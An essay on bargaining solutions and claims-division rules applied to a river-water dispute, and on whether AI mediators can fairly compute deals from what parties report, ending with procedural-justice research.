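Kalai's egalitarian solution of 1977 avoids this. It selects the highest feasible point at which both parties gain equally, f − f₀ = c − c₀. For the river, f = 200 − 2f, so the farmers get 66.7 units and the city 33.3, and each side has a utility of 66.7. It is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, strong monotonicity, and weak versions of the efficiency and scale conditions. Strong monotonicity means that no party loses when more deals become possible.

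The weaker efficiency condition can lead to waste. Suppose the city valued its first 60 units at 0.5 each instead of 2. Its utility could then never exceed 30, so the rule would hold the farmers to 30 as well. The city would take 60 units and the farmers 30, and 10 units would run to the sea although the farmers could use them. Amending the rule to give the farmers the leftover water would make it lose strong monotonicity.

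The utilitarian solution maximises the sum f + c. Along the river's efficient line this sum equals 200 − f, so it peaks at 160 when the farmers get 40 units, the least that efficiency allows. The rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and Nash's fourth condition but violates scale invariance and both kinds of monotonicity. It also ignores the fallback, so it can recommend a deal that one side would refuse.

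There are many other rules. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats fairness in machine learning as a bargaining problem, compares several of these rules with Chun's equal-loss solution of 1988. Under Chun's solution, both parties end up equally far below their best results. In the river example, that means 100 − f = 120 − c, so the farmers get 60 units.

| Rule | What it does | Farmers' water | City's water | Farmers' utility | City's utility |
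|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximises the sum of utilities | 40 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Nash | Maximises the product of gains | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Equal loss | Equalises shortfalls from the best result | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equalises fractions of the best gain | 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 75 |
| Egalitarian | Equalises gains | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The rules differ mainly in how they treat the fact that the city gets twice as much from each unit as the farmers do. The utilitarian rule gives the city more water for this reason, because the water does more good there, while the egalitarian rule gives it less, because the city needs less to reach the same level. The difference doesn't affect the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions, because scale invariance removes the comparison. If the city's value per unit fell from 2 to 0.5, these two rules would still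 give the farmers 50 and 62.5 units, while the utilitarian rule would increase the farmers' share from 40 units to all 100.

So a mediator who uses the egalitarian or utilitarian rule needs an exchange rate between the parties' utilities, and the parties' own choices don't reveal one. Money could provide one, but this would count a dollar as worth the same to a poor farmer as to a rich city, which many people would dispute. Nash pointed out that if the parties can pay each other and value money at a constant rate, his solution gives both the same profit. In the river example, the city would take 60 units and pay the farmers 40, leaving each side with 80. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions then give the same division, which also satisfies the utilitarian rule because the total is as high as it can be.

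### When the claims add up to more than the water

Another family of rules doesn't use utilities. These rules divide an amount among parties whose claims add up to more than that amount. Thomson credits a paper by O'Neill with starting this literature, which grew out of bankruptcies and inheritances as much as natural resources. Suppose the farmers claim 100 units, the city claims 60, and the river still holds only 100.

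The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. Here that fraction is 100/160, so the farmers get 62.5 units. The equal-awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed, so each side gets 50. The equal-losses rule divides the shortfall equally. The claims exceed the water by 60 units, so each side gives up 30, and the farmers get 70.

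The Talmudic rule takes its name from a case about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person has conceded half the garment, so they split only the other half equally, and the first person gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. In the river example, the city has conceded 40 units by claiming only 60, and the farmers have conceded nothing. The farmers get those 40 units and half of the disputed 60, so they again end up with 70.

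The equal-losses and Talmudic rules agree here, but in a drought they no longer do:

| Rule | Farmers / city, with 100 units | Farmers / city, with 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 62.5 / 37.5 | 31.25 / 18.75 |
| Equal awards | 50 / 50 | 25 / 25 |
| Equal losses | 70 / 30 | 45 / 5 |
| Talmudic | 70 / 30 | 25 / 25 |

With only 50 units, both parties claim more than the whole river, so under the Talmudic rule all of it is in dispute and each gets 25 units. Under the equal-losses rule, the city gets 5. A mediator who proposes equal losses because it looks reasonable in a normal year could leave a city without drinking water in a dry one.

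For 100 units, the proportional division matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the equal-awards division matches the Nash solution. They match because each party claims the most it could use, values every unit up to that amount equally, and has a fallback of zero. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its best possible result, which here is also the same fraction of its claim.

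These rules are easier to explain to farmers than a product of utilities, but somebody has to decide which claims count. A claim might rest on what a party could use, what it used last year or what a court has recognised. If the parties state their own claims, most of the rules give them a reason to exaggerate. Much of the western United States allocates water by seniority, so the holder of the oldest right takes its full amount before the next holder gets anything. If the farmers have the older right, they get all 100 units.

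Every rule here except seniority gives the farmers between 40 and 70 units when the river holds 100. That range is wide, but it excludes both the deal in which desperate farmers accept 10 units and the one that leaves the city with 5. A mediator who can't decide which rule is right could still object to both deals.

### A forecast or a standard of fairness?

Nash wanted to determine "the amount of satisfaction each individual should expect to get", which sounds more like a forecast than a moral claim. He assumed that both bargainers are highly rational and know each other's preferences, and he justified symmetry by their equal skill. But he also called the deals at the solution point "fair bargains". Kıbrıs classes Nash's own reading as a description of what negotiators do, which should be judged by how well it fits real negotiations. Kalai and Smorodinsky also presented their axioms as describing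 how players behave. Kıbrıs gives a second reading, in which the rule is the kind of advice an arbitrator gives. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, mention readings closer to the second, such as the recommendation of a benevolent planner with no interest of their own.

The best support for the forecast comes from models of the bargaining itself. In Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, one player proposes a split, the other either accepts it or makes a counterproposal, and both lose something by delay. Rubinstein proved in 1982 that perfectly rational players agree on the first proposal. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed four years later that this agreement approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. But in 1984 Moulin devised a different game in which rational players arrive at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The split that rational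 people accept therefore depends on the bargaining procedure, which a mediator often chooses.

Even a perfect forecast of an agreement would not show that the agreement is fair. If the parties differ in bargaining power, economists use a weighted version of the Nash solution that maximises (f − f₀)ᵖ × (c − c₀)¹⁻ᵖ, where p is the farmers' share of the bargaining power. In the river example the farmers get 100p units, as long as that is at least 40. Farmers with 0.4 of the power therefore get 40 units, instead of the 50 they would get with equal power. This is a sensible prediction, but few people think that anyone deserves less water for being a weaker bargainer.

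Fear has a similar effect. Suppose a bad year would ruin the farmers, so that a certain 25 units is worth as much to them as an even chance of 100 units or none. A utility equal to the square root of their water describes this attitude. The product √x × (200 − 2x), where x is the farmers' water, now peaks at 33.3 units. Since the city cannot use the extra water, the Nash solution gives the farmers 40, which is 10 fewer than they would get without the fear. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also cuts their allocation, from 62.5 units to about 55. Kıbrıs reports a general proof that under both rules a party does better when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Anxious people probably do settle for less, but they are often anxious because they are poor, so it is strange for a standard of fairness to give them less.

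The philosopher John Rawls objected to basing justice on Nash bargaining because the result depends on what each side can threaten and because there are too many rival solutions. Studtmann (2025) tries to answer both objections in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*. He argues that rational agents who follow a suitable moral rule would first choose rights that determine what each of them gets if bargaining fails, and would set these fallbacks as high as possible, which equalises bargaining power. This may work for a social contract, but a mediator has no authority to grant new rights before the talks begin.

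To choose among solutions, Studtmann proposes a "Kantian" one that satisfies all four of Nash's conditions and strong monotonicity too. Among rules that always pick a feasible outcome, only Nash's meets his four conditions, and it fails strong monotonicity. The Kantian solution can meet all five because it sometimes lies outside the feasible set. In those cases it would allot the parties more water than the river can supply, so Studtmann treats it as an ideal for practical rules to approach.

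The forecast can still be useful to a mediator who cares about fairness. When a village without a lawyer faces a city with professional negotiators, the unweighted Nash solution gives the village what it could expect if it had equally good negotiators. This corrects for unequal skill but not for any inequality in the fallbacks.

### Should a fair rule ever toss a coin?

Suppose two villages want the same pump and cannot share it. If they would be equally well off without a deal, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for it. Nash accepted this and wrote that a fair bargain might leave who gains in the end to chance.

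Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that this makes both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions irrational. His argument uses the standard theory of rational choice under risk, in which a lottery is worth the average of its possible outcomes. If the arbitrator's utility is u₁ for giving the pump to the first village and u₂ for giving it to the second, the coin toss is worth ½u₁ + ½u₂, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. The Nash solution requires the arbitrator to strictly prefer the toss to giving the pump to either village outright. A rational arbitrator could be indifferent between these options but could never have that preference.

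Peitler would replace it with the relative utilitarian solution, which divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could have made and maximises the sum. In the river example the sum is f/100 + c/120, which is highest when the farmers get 40 units. Rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change the solution, as it can under the ordinary utilitarian rule. But Peitler notes that when two people who are indifferent to risk divide a dollar, every efficient division is optimal under his rule, including one that gives the whole dollar to one person. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee the weaker party any share.

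Peter Diamond raised the conflict between rational choice and equal chances in 1967, and some later writers concluded that a group should give up the standard theory of rational choice because equal chances are part of fairness. On this view, the village that loses the coin toss at least had a chance, which it would not have had if the arbitrator had picked the other village. Peitler replies that fairness means giving everyone equal consideration, which does not require equal expected results. He thinks a coin toss appeals to people for other reasons. They may value being treated alike, the toss is an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To set these reasons aside, he suggests imagining an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret.

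That test doesn't suit mediation, because a mediator cannot toss a coin in secret when the parties have to agree to the toss. Peitler accepts that a rational arbitrator may prefer a public toss if the parties care about the procedure. His objection is also weak when the resource is easy to divide. In the river example, the Nash solution gives each party 50 units without a lottery.

If lotteries are banned and one village must get the better of two wells, Xu and Yoshihara's version of the Nash solution can select both possible allocations as equally good. The rule treats the villages alike, since swapping their names only swaps the two allocations. But the villages can carry out only one allocation, and either one is unequal.

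### Compromise without utility numbers

Few farmers could state their utility from 62.5 units of water, and some would not want to, but they can usually say which of two deals they prefer. But Kıbrıs describes a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley showing that a rule for two parties based only on how each ranks the deals must either always favour the same party or always select the fallback. Recent work avoids this problem by measuring the deals themselves.

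In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) consider a mediator who knows only in which direction each party would like to move from the current proposal. They prove that no method limited to this information can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In their example, two parties bargain over a point between 0 and 1, and each wants it as close as possible to its own end. If both dislike distance in the same way, the two solutions lie at the midpoint. If one party's dislike instead grows slowly at first and then steeply, the solutions move, but each party still wants to go in the same direction, so the mediator cannot distinguish the two cases.

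Their alternative adjusts the proposal step by step, giving more weight to whichever party is further from its favourite outcome. If the farmers' favourite is all 100 units and the city asks for exactly 60, the process ends with 70 units for the farmers, halfway between the 100 they want and the 40 the city would leave them. This again compares the two sides, because it treats a unit of water as equally important to both.

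*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) measures how good an outcome is for a party by the share of possible outcomes that are no better for that party. The compromise is the outcome that makes the worse-off party's share as large as possible. In the divisions of the river that waste no water, the farmers get between 40 and 100 units. If they get 70, half of these divisions are no better for the farmers and half are no better for the city. Any other division lowers one side's share, so 70 is the compromise.

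They also designed a procedure, the multimatum, that leads two rational parties to this outcome even if the mediator does not know what either of them wants. One side offers a range of deals. The other either picks a deal from it or replies with a range at least as wide, from which the first side must choose. If the farmers offer any division that gives them between 70 and 100 units, the city can take the one that gives them 70. It could instead reply with the range from 40 to 70, but the farmers would then choose 70 anyway. If the farmers offer only 80 to 100, the city can reply with 40 to 60, and the farmers get 60. Each side therefore does best by being about as generous as the other.

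The result depends on which outcomes are on the list and how they are weighted. If the list also includes the wasteful divisions, in which the farmers get fewer than 40 units, the same calculation gives the farmers 50 units instead of 70. Echenique and Núñez's theorems, however, exclude lists like this, in which the city is indifferent among so many options. They also prove that changing the weights can make any efficient outcome the compromise, as long as neither party gets everything it wants. They do not claim to have solved the ethical problem of comparing two people's gains, and they have yet to find axioms that would justify one set of weights over another. The method works for only two parties, so it cannot yet include the fishing village.

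## Can an AI mediator compute a fair deal from what the parties tell it?

To propose the Nash solution, a mediator needs to know each party's fallback and how much that party values every possible deal. The river example gave these numbers. In a real dispute, most of them have to come from the farmers and the city, who know their answers will affect how much water they get. Even honest answers can lead to an unfair division if one side's fallback is unfair.

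### When one side can manage without a deal

Suppose the farmers dig a canal upstream of the reservoir. If the talks fail, they can now take 40 units on their own, the city gets 10, and the other 50 go to waste. The city values each unit at 2, so the fallback is (40, 20) instead of (0, 0). The Nash solution maximises

(f − 40) × (c − 20).

For efficient deals, c = 200 − 2f, so the product is (f − 40)(180 − 2f), which peaks at f = 65. The farmers' share rises from 50 units to 65, and the city's falls to 35. Each side gets the water it could have had without a deal, plus half of the remaining 50 units.

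The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives the farmers 65 units here, and the egalitarian solution gives them 73.3. The utilitarian rule still gives them 40, so they have no reason to sign.

If the farmers widen the canal until they can take 60 units without a deal, the Nash solution gives them 75. They gain one unit in the deal for every two more they can take without one, although the canal adds no water to the river. Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, expects that AI will make it normal to agree quickly on the middle of a visible bargaining range. But he also expects sophisticated negotiators to shift that range in their own favour, as the farmers do by widening the canal.

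Whether the farmers deserve the extra water depends on how they came by their fallback. They might have spent years saving for the canal, in which case ignoring that history would penalize them for planning ahead. They might just be lucky to live upstream. They might have armed men guarding the canal, or their grandparents might have driven another community off the land it crosses. The Nash solution is 65 units in all of these cases, because the formula uses only one fact about the canal, the number 40.

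Readers raised this problem on the forum Hacker News in April 2026, when a developer with the username sanity launched Mediator.ai, a service that combines language models with the Nash solution (*Show HN*, 2026). One reader complained that the service seemed not to account for power. Another replied that the Nash solution does account for it, whereas in everyday fairness people pretend that an armed robber isn't allowed to take your things, which works only while a state is there to punish him. The reply reasonably describes what people will agree to under threat, but it doesn't make the robber's terms fair. It also suggests a remedy, since the state protects the victim by changing what happens if the two don't agree.

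### Using a different baseline

A mediator could replace the real fallback in the formula with another baseline, such as what each party is legally entitled to. If neither side has a right to take water without the other's consent, the baseline is zero for both and the Nash solution is again 50 units each. The farmers would still gain, because they can take only 40 alone. If a court had ruled that the farmers were entitled to 20 units and the city to 30, the solution would be 45 for the farmers and 55 for the city.

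The real fallback still determines whether anyone signs. If the canal could carry 70 units, the farmers would refuse an equal split however well the mediator justified it. Even with a 40-unit canal, they might reject 50 units and hold out for 65. A better formula doesn't help in these cases. Somebody has to change the fallback, as a court would by closing the canal. A mediator can help a little by telling the city what a court would probably award, but only if the city can afford to sue and the farmers would obey the ruling.

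Someone also has to choose the baseline. The law may not settle it, since the Watercourses Convention only lists factors to consider and a strict rule of seniority could give the farmers everything. Legal rights can also differ greatly from what people can use. The US Supreme Court held in *Winters v. United States* (1908) that creating an Indian reservation also reserved water for it, but many tribes still lack the pipes and canals to use their share. A formula that starts from what these tribes would have without a deal would carry that disadvantage into the new agreement. Starting from their legal rights would avoid this, but the mediator would then have to decide which old wrongs to count and how far back to go.

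An earlier agreement can also serve as a baseline. Commenters on the launch post discussed an example from Mediator.ai's home page, in which Maya and Daniel, two partners in a bakery, had agreed to split it equally. Maya now wants 70%, Daniel wants to keep his half, and the service proposes 60/40 with a way for Daniel to work back to an equal share. One reader thought this was merely a compromise between the original agreement and Maya's power play. Another replied that Daniel had stopped doing half the work. They disagreed about whether the old contract was still the right baseline, which the Nash solution can't determine.

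A mediator could at least do the calculation both ways and show the parties the results. In the river example, the farmers get 65 units if the calculation starts from the real fallback and 50 if it starts from the equal baseline, so 15 of their units depend on the canal. The city could then argue about the canal openly.

### Getting numbers out of people

Even with an agreed fallback, the mediator needs to know how much each party values the possible outcomes, and the simplest method is to ask. In *AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010), 24 pairs of students prepared to negotiate a job contract. One student in each pair divided 100 points among the issues and then gave a number to every option, such as each possible salary. The other only ranked the issues and the options. Ranking took an average of 3 minutes 32 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 6 seconds for assigning numbers. The students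 who ranked also found their task easier and rated their answers as more accurate, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9.

AutoMed, an automated mediator, worked from such rankings. It turned them back into numbers by assuming that the options on each issue were evenly spaced in value, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. It then multiplied each score by the importance of the issue. A salary of 12,000 therefore scored exactly halfway between salaries of 7,000 and 20,000.

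Small differences in the scores can reverse the ranking of two deals. In an example from Chalamish and Kraus, a job candidate compares a deal with the middle salary and the best pension to one with the top salary and an ordinary pension. Chalamish and Kraus score the first deal at about 9.2 and the second at 8, but they gave the ordinary pension no points. Under their rule it should get half the points for pensions, because having no pension is worse. The second deal then scores 9.5 and ranks above the first.

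The program ranked all possible deals in each side's order of preference. It then proposed the deal with the best combined rank among those between the parties' latest offers, breaking ties by the gap between the two ranks. Chalamish and Kraus present these proposals as Nash solutions, but adding ranks is closer to the utilitarian rule.

In a test of AutoMed, 82 students played Britain and Zimbabwe in talks over a tobacco treaty with 432 possible outcomes. All 21 pairs with the mediator reached full agreement, compared with 15 of the 20 pairs without it, and the mediated pairs finished sooner. Seven of the 21 accepted a deal that AutoMed had proposed. Average satisfaction was 7.3 out of 10 with the mediator and 6.6 without it, but almost all of the difference came from the students playing Britain, the stronger party. Their average was 7.9 with the mediator and 6.65 without it, while the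 average for Zimbabwe was 6.7 with it and 6.6 without.

The result is impressive for such a simple program, but the researchers had assigned everyone's preferences and given AutoMed the same rankings. The test therefore shows what a mediator can do when it has accurate information and nobody could have lied to it. Chalamish and Kraus also admit that looking for the middle ground between the latest offers will favour a negotiator who refuses to make concessions.

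### Asking a language model to compare deals

Mediator.ai tries to spare people from having to put numbers on their preferences. EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* says Ian Clarke, the founder of the peer-to-peer network Freenet, developed it. Clarke became interested in the problem after he and his fiancée hired a mediator for their prenuptial agreement and he felt there was no systematic way to arrive at the final text. He then learned about the Nash solution and concluded that people rarely used it because even experts struggle to write down a utility function for a complicated deal.

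According to his launch post, a language model first interviews each party about what it wants. Clarke found that language models are bad at estimating utilities directly but good at predicting which of two drafts a person would prefer, so the system estimates utilities from many such comparisons. A genetic algorithm then searches for a good agreement. It starts with a collection of candidates, keeps the ones that score best, combines and alters them to make new ones, and repeats.

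According to its title, the post aims to "systematize fairness", but the text describes a different aim, finding an agreement that all parties are likely to accept.

Comparisons between definite outcomes reveal the order of a party's preferences but not their strength. *GENEGO* (2026) describes an AI that negotiates for one side and uses comparisons, together with the Bradley–Terry model, to work out what the other side prefers. The model gives every option a score such that the chance of A beating B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores. This works well for ranking options. But suppose a language model speaking for the farmers always chooses 60 units over 50, and always chooses 50 over 10. The scores would show which amounts the farmers prefer, but not that dropping from 50 units to 10 would hurt them far more than dropping from 60 to 50.

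The Nash solution needs that information, which a mediator can get by asking the parties about gambles. If the farmers would be as happy with 25 units for certain as with a 50% chance of 100 units and a 50% chance of none, then 25 units has half the utility of 100 for them. Few people have ready answers to questions like this. A language model can answer hundreds of them on the farmers' behalf after a single interview, but most of its answers will be guesses about things the farmers never said.

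### Directions and learned models

Another option is to work without utilities. *Mediation Process Tasks in Preference Identification* describes an older method called Joint Gains, in which the mediator starts from a current proposal and uses a series of comparisons to find the direction in which each party would most like to move it. The mediator then calculates a direction that is better for everyone and asks each party how far they would like to move in that direction. *Mediation with incomplete information* likewise assumes that the mediator has only comparisons, and adds that the mediator can infer some of them from the parties' offers.

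Gupta and colleagues point out that methods that only make mutual improvements stop once any further change would make one side worse off. If the first proposal gives the farmers 90 units and the city 10, no change is better for both, so the process ends there. Their algorithm continues until the farmers have 70 units. The mediator only has to ask whether a party prefers a new proposal to the current one, and the party can answer "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

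That may still require many questions. In a simulation with ten investors who had to agree on a shared portfolio, Gupta and colleagues allowed between 1 and 10,000 comparisons per investor at every step. More comparisons gave more accurate results, and portfolios with more stocks needed more comparisons. No farmer would answer 10,000 questions, so in practice a language model would have to answer for the farmer here too.

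The algorithm also ignores fallbacks when it adjusts the proposal, so the farmers get 70 units whatever the two sides could get without a deal. This protects the city from the canal as long as the farmers can take less than 70 units on their own. If they could take more, they would reject the proposal.

A system can also learn from past negotiations, but Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) warn in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* that a model trained on human deals reproduces their imbalances of power and people's habit of settling too early. They used a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step. During the last steps, they pushed its output towards the Nash solution and away from any result that left a party below its fallback.

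The method scored 99% on the paper's measure of closeness to the Nash solution when tested on artificial problems. It scored 89% and 54% on two collections of real human negotiations, which was 20 to 60 percentage points better than similar models without the correction. It never left anyone below their fallback. But the method takes the fallbacks as given, whether or not they are just. It also produces a pair of utilities, not a contract, so someone still has to find terms that deliver them.

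### When it pays to lie

All of these methods depend on what the parties say. In the discussion of Mediator.ai, one reader predicted that people would pretend to care far more than they do and that the most demanding person would win. Another replied that the Nash solution prevents this, which is true for one kind of exaggeration. The Nash solution is scale invariant, so the city gains nothing by multiplying all its utilities, including its fallback, by ten. But under the utilitarian rule, farmers with a fallback of zero could triple their stated utilities and take the whole river.

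Other lies do work against the Nash solution. With the canal in place, the city's true fallback is 10 units, worth 20. If it claims a fallback of 20 units, worth 40, the product becomes (f − 40)(160 − 2f), which peaks at f = 60, and the city gets 40 units instead of 35. Farmers can also gain by hiding their fear of a bad year. When neither side can take any water alone, they get 40 units if they admit how much they fear one and 50 if they conceal it.

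| Rule and true fallbacks | What the city does | City's water if honest | City's water if it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, 40 and 10 units | Multiplies its utilities by ten | 35 | 35 |
| Nash, 40 and 10 units | Claims a fallback of 20 units | 35 | 40 |
| Nash, zero | Hides its 60-unit limit | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, zero | Hides its 60-unit limit | 37.5 | 50 |
| Egalitarian, zero | Claims that a unit is worth 1, not 2 | 33.3 | 50 |
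| Direction-based, zero | Claims to want all 100 units | 30 | 50 |

If the city hides the 60-unit limit, it gains 12.5 units under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as much as it would gain by actually planting the extra lawns. Hiding the limit gains it nothing under the Nash solution, so the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition critics disliked, is an advantage here.

Gupta and colleagues designed their method to resist exaggeration. In one simulation, they distorted the stated utilities of half the participants without changing anyone's order of preference. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted to favour the participants with the distorted numbers, while the direction-based solution stayed balanced. But the method protects only against lies about how strongly a party feels. It also asks for each party's favourite outcome, so a city that says it wants the whole river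 gets 20 more units.

A party that exaggerates what it could get without a deal risks losing the deal. Suppose the farmers say they could take 60 units without one and the city says it could get 45. Those add up to 105, more than there is to divide, so the mediator concludes that no agreement is possible, even though 50 units will actually go to waste without one. Neither side knows exactly how far the other will exaggerate, so in the interviews each has to guess how far it can go without preventing a deal, as it would in ordinary haggling.

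Even if an AI mediator keeps the parties' answers confidential, they have a reason to deceive it, because it uses those answers to decide how much each of them gets. Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion (2026), in *Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations*, observe that negotiators withhold information to protect their position and often end up with inefficient contracts. They propose an AI intermediary that takes private information from both sides and writes the best terms without necessarily revealing it. The farmers could then admit a weakness without the city hearing about it, but the admission could still reduce what they get.

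### A limit on every mediator

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no formula can fully solve this problem, even in a very simple trade. A seller owns one item and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the item is worth to them but knows only the probabilities for the other side. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile. The theorem states that no procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

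1. The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
2. Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
3. Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
4. No outsider has to put in money.

Despite its second condition, the theorem applies to haggling and private caucuses as well as questionnaires. A mediator could in principle ask the parties for their true values and then play the strategies they would have used in a negotiation, however long. If that negotiation met the other three conditions, this version with honest reporting would meet all four, which the theorem shows is impossible.

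A simpler case shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose the farmers own a block of water worth s to them and b to the city, and the mediator wants honesty to be each side's best choice whatever the other side reports. The price the city pays can't depend on its own report, or the city would understate the water's value to lower the price. The city must also buy exactly when b is greater than s, so the price has to be s. By the same reasoning, the farmers must receive b. But b is greater than s, so the mediator is short by b − s, the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that some shortfall remains even if honesty only has to be the best choice on average.

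Suppose s and b are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A trade is worthwhile half the time. Without a subsidy, the best any mediator can do is complete the trades in which the city values the water at least 25 more than the farmers do, which happens 28% of the time. A mediator can do this by taking a sealed offer from each side and splitting the difference if the offers overlap. If the water is worth 60 to the city and 40 to the farmers, the city offers about 48, the farmers ask for about 52, and the deal fails. The trades that fail are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get 84% of the possible gains.

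So a company should not promise an AI mediator that always finds a worthwhile deal, can't be fooled, needs no subsidy and leaves everyone free to walk away. Asking cleverer questions does not get around the theorem if the mediator still has to rely on what the parties choose to tell it. The builder has to give up one of these conditions. For example, a government could subsidize water deals to make them happen, but if it forced the parties to take part, the process would no longer be mediation.

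The theorem has limits. If everyone knows that the water is worth less than 40 to the farmers and more than 60 to the city, a fixed price of 50 suits both, and nobody has to report anything. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer also showed in 1987 that a procedure can meet all four conditions if the parties own the item jointly, in shares that are not too unequal. Very unequal fallbacks can therefore make a good agreement both harder to find and less fair.

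Most importantly, the theorem concerns private information, and much of what matters in a river dispute can be checked. A mediator could estimate the canal's capacity from satellite images and the city's needs from its population and past meter readings. The farmers' fear of a bad year is much harder to verify. Checking facts is probably a better use of an AI mediator's time than asking cleverer questions, provided it does so for both sides. A city can supply engineers' reports to support its figures, while the farmers may have nothing in writing.

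## When does a fair procedure make a deal legitimate?

A mediator that can't check what the parties say, or can't decide whether the farmers should get 50 units of water or 62.5, could let the parties choose the division and focus on the process. If both sides had a proper say, knew the relevant facts and signed freely, the deal may be good enough whatever its terms. That depends on how a fair procedure makes its result fair, and on whether the parties can tell a fair procedure from one that only feels fair.

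### Three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described three ways in which a procedure can be connected to a fair result.

In perfect procedural justice, people already have a standard for the right result and a procedure that is certain to reach it. Suppose two farmers want equal shares of a tank of water. One pours it into two barrels and the other picks a barrel. The one who pours will make the barrels equal, because otherwise the other farmer will take the fuller one.

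In imperfect procedural justice, people have a standard for the right outcome but no procedure that always reaches it. Rawls's example was a criminal trial, which sometimes convicts an innocent person even when everyone follows the rules. A court that divides a river's water by how much each farm used fifty years ago has the same problem, because the records may be wrong or lost.

In pure procedural justice, a result is fair because a fair procedure produced it, and there is no separate standard for judging the result. If two villages have equally good claims to a pump, a coin toss is a fair way to decide who gets it, and the result is fair whichever village wins. But somebody has to actually toss the coin, and a mediator can't give the pump to one village just because it might have won.

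Mediation is not perfect procedural justice, because no mediator can guarantee a particular division between parties who are free to refuse it. It is imperfect procedural justice for anyone who thinks that one rule, such as the Nash solution, gives the right answer. If Stulberg is right that any agreement is just when the process has his six features, mediation is close to pure procedural justice. But talks over a reservoir may not give both sides the same chance, as a coin toss between two villages does. If the farmers will lose their crop next week and the city can wait, even a polite and honest negotiation will favour the city.

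Another of Rawls's categories, quasi-pure procedural justice, suits mediation better. He thought that a just constitution often allows several different laws, and that whichever of them the legislature properly passes is just. In the river example, the bargaining rules gave the farmers between 40 and 70 units. Since nobody has shown which rule is right, a fair process could reasonably settle the farmers' share within that range. It could not justify a deal that left them with 10 units, and it would not justify the outcome to the fishing village, which had no part in the process.

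### Feeling that a process is fair

Social scientists often call a decision legitimate if people believe they ought to accept it, while philosophers usually mean that people really do have good reason to accept it. The farmers who settle for 50 units because the mediator lied about the city leaving may wrongly believe that the process was fair. A party can also make the opposite mistake and call honest talks rigged because it disliked the result.

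The fair-procedure aim is about good reasons, but nearly all the experimental evidence is about people's beliefs. Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler (2011) explain in *Procedural Justice and the Rule of Law* that lawyers use "procedural justice" for the fairness of a process, while psychologists use it for people's judgments of that fairness. Four things mainly shape these judgments: whether people could tell their side of the story (which psychologists call voice), whether they were treated with respect, whether the person in charge was neutral, and whether that person seemed to mean well.

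The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started this research in the 1970s. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews their work and the hundreds of studies that followed. Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments, from decision control, which is influence over the result. People who bargain without help have both. In mediation, they give up some process control but keep decision control. In an American-style trial, they keep process control because each side presents its own case, but a judge or jury decides the result.

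Thibaut and Walker asked American students to compare ways of resolving imagined disputes, described without words like "judge" or "lawyer". A strong majority thought the fairest method was for advocates to argue each side before a third party, who then decided. Later studies found the same preference in European countries where judges lead the investigation, while people in Asian countries tended to split their support between the advocate method and mediation. It seems many people will let someone else decide if they can present their case. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued presenting their own case because it should help them win.

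In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this explanation by letting people speak when their comments could not change the decision. An experimenter set the workload for students in a simulated job and assigned them at random to three groups. The first group had no chance to comment. The second heard a tentative, demanding schedule, gave their opinions and then got a schedule closer to what they had asked for. The experimenter told the third group that his decision was final, invited comments anyway, listened, and calmly repeated the decision.

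The students who had changed the schedule gave the highest fairness ratings, which is hard to interpret because they also got a better result. But the students who commented on a final decision rated the process as fairer than those who never spoke did. They also felt they had more control, even though the experimenter had told them plainly that they had none.

Lind and Tom Tyler explain such results by standing in the group. People who are listened to politely see that they count as members. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, offer an explanation closer to Thibaut and Walker's, that people who have a say come to expect to get what they want. This would be less comforting for a mediator than Lind and Tyler's theory, because the good feeling would rest on a prediction that may be false. People may not even need to speak to find a process fair.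 In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair participants thought the process was, but actually speaking did not.

### Does this apply to deals that people can refuse?

Much of the early research was about judges, police and employers, whose decisions people usually have to live with. Non-binding arbitration is closer to mediation, because either side can reject the award and go to trial. In the 1980s New Jersey made it compulsory for car-accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to clear its courts. But few of these cases had been going to trial. The share that ended in a private settlement fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would have settled now chose a hearing. When MacCoun and his colleagues surveyed the litigants, the most popular reason for choosing a hearing was to "tell my side of the story", which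 both plaintiffs and defendants rated above winning.

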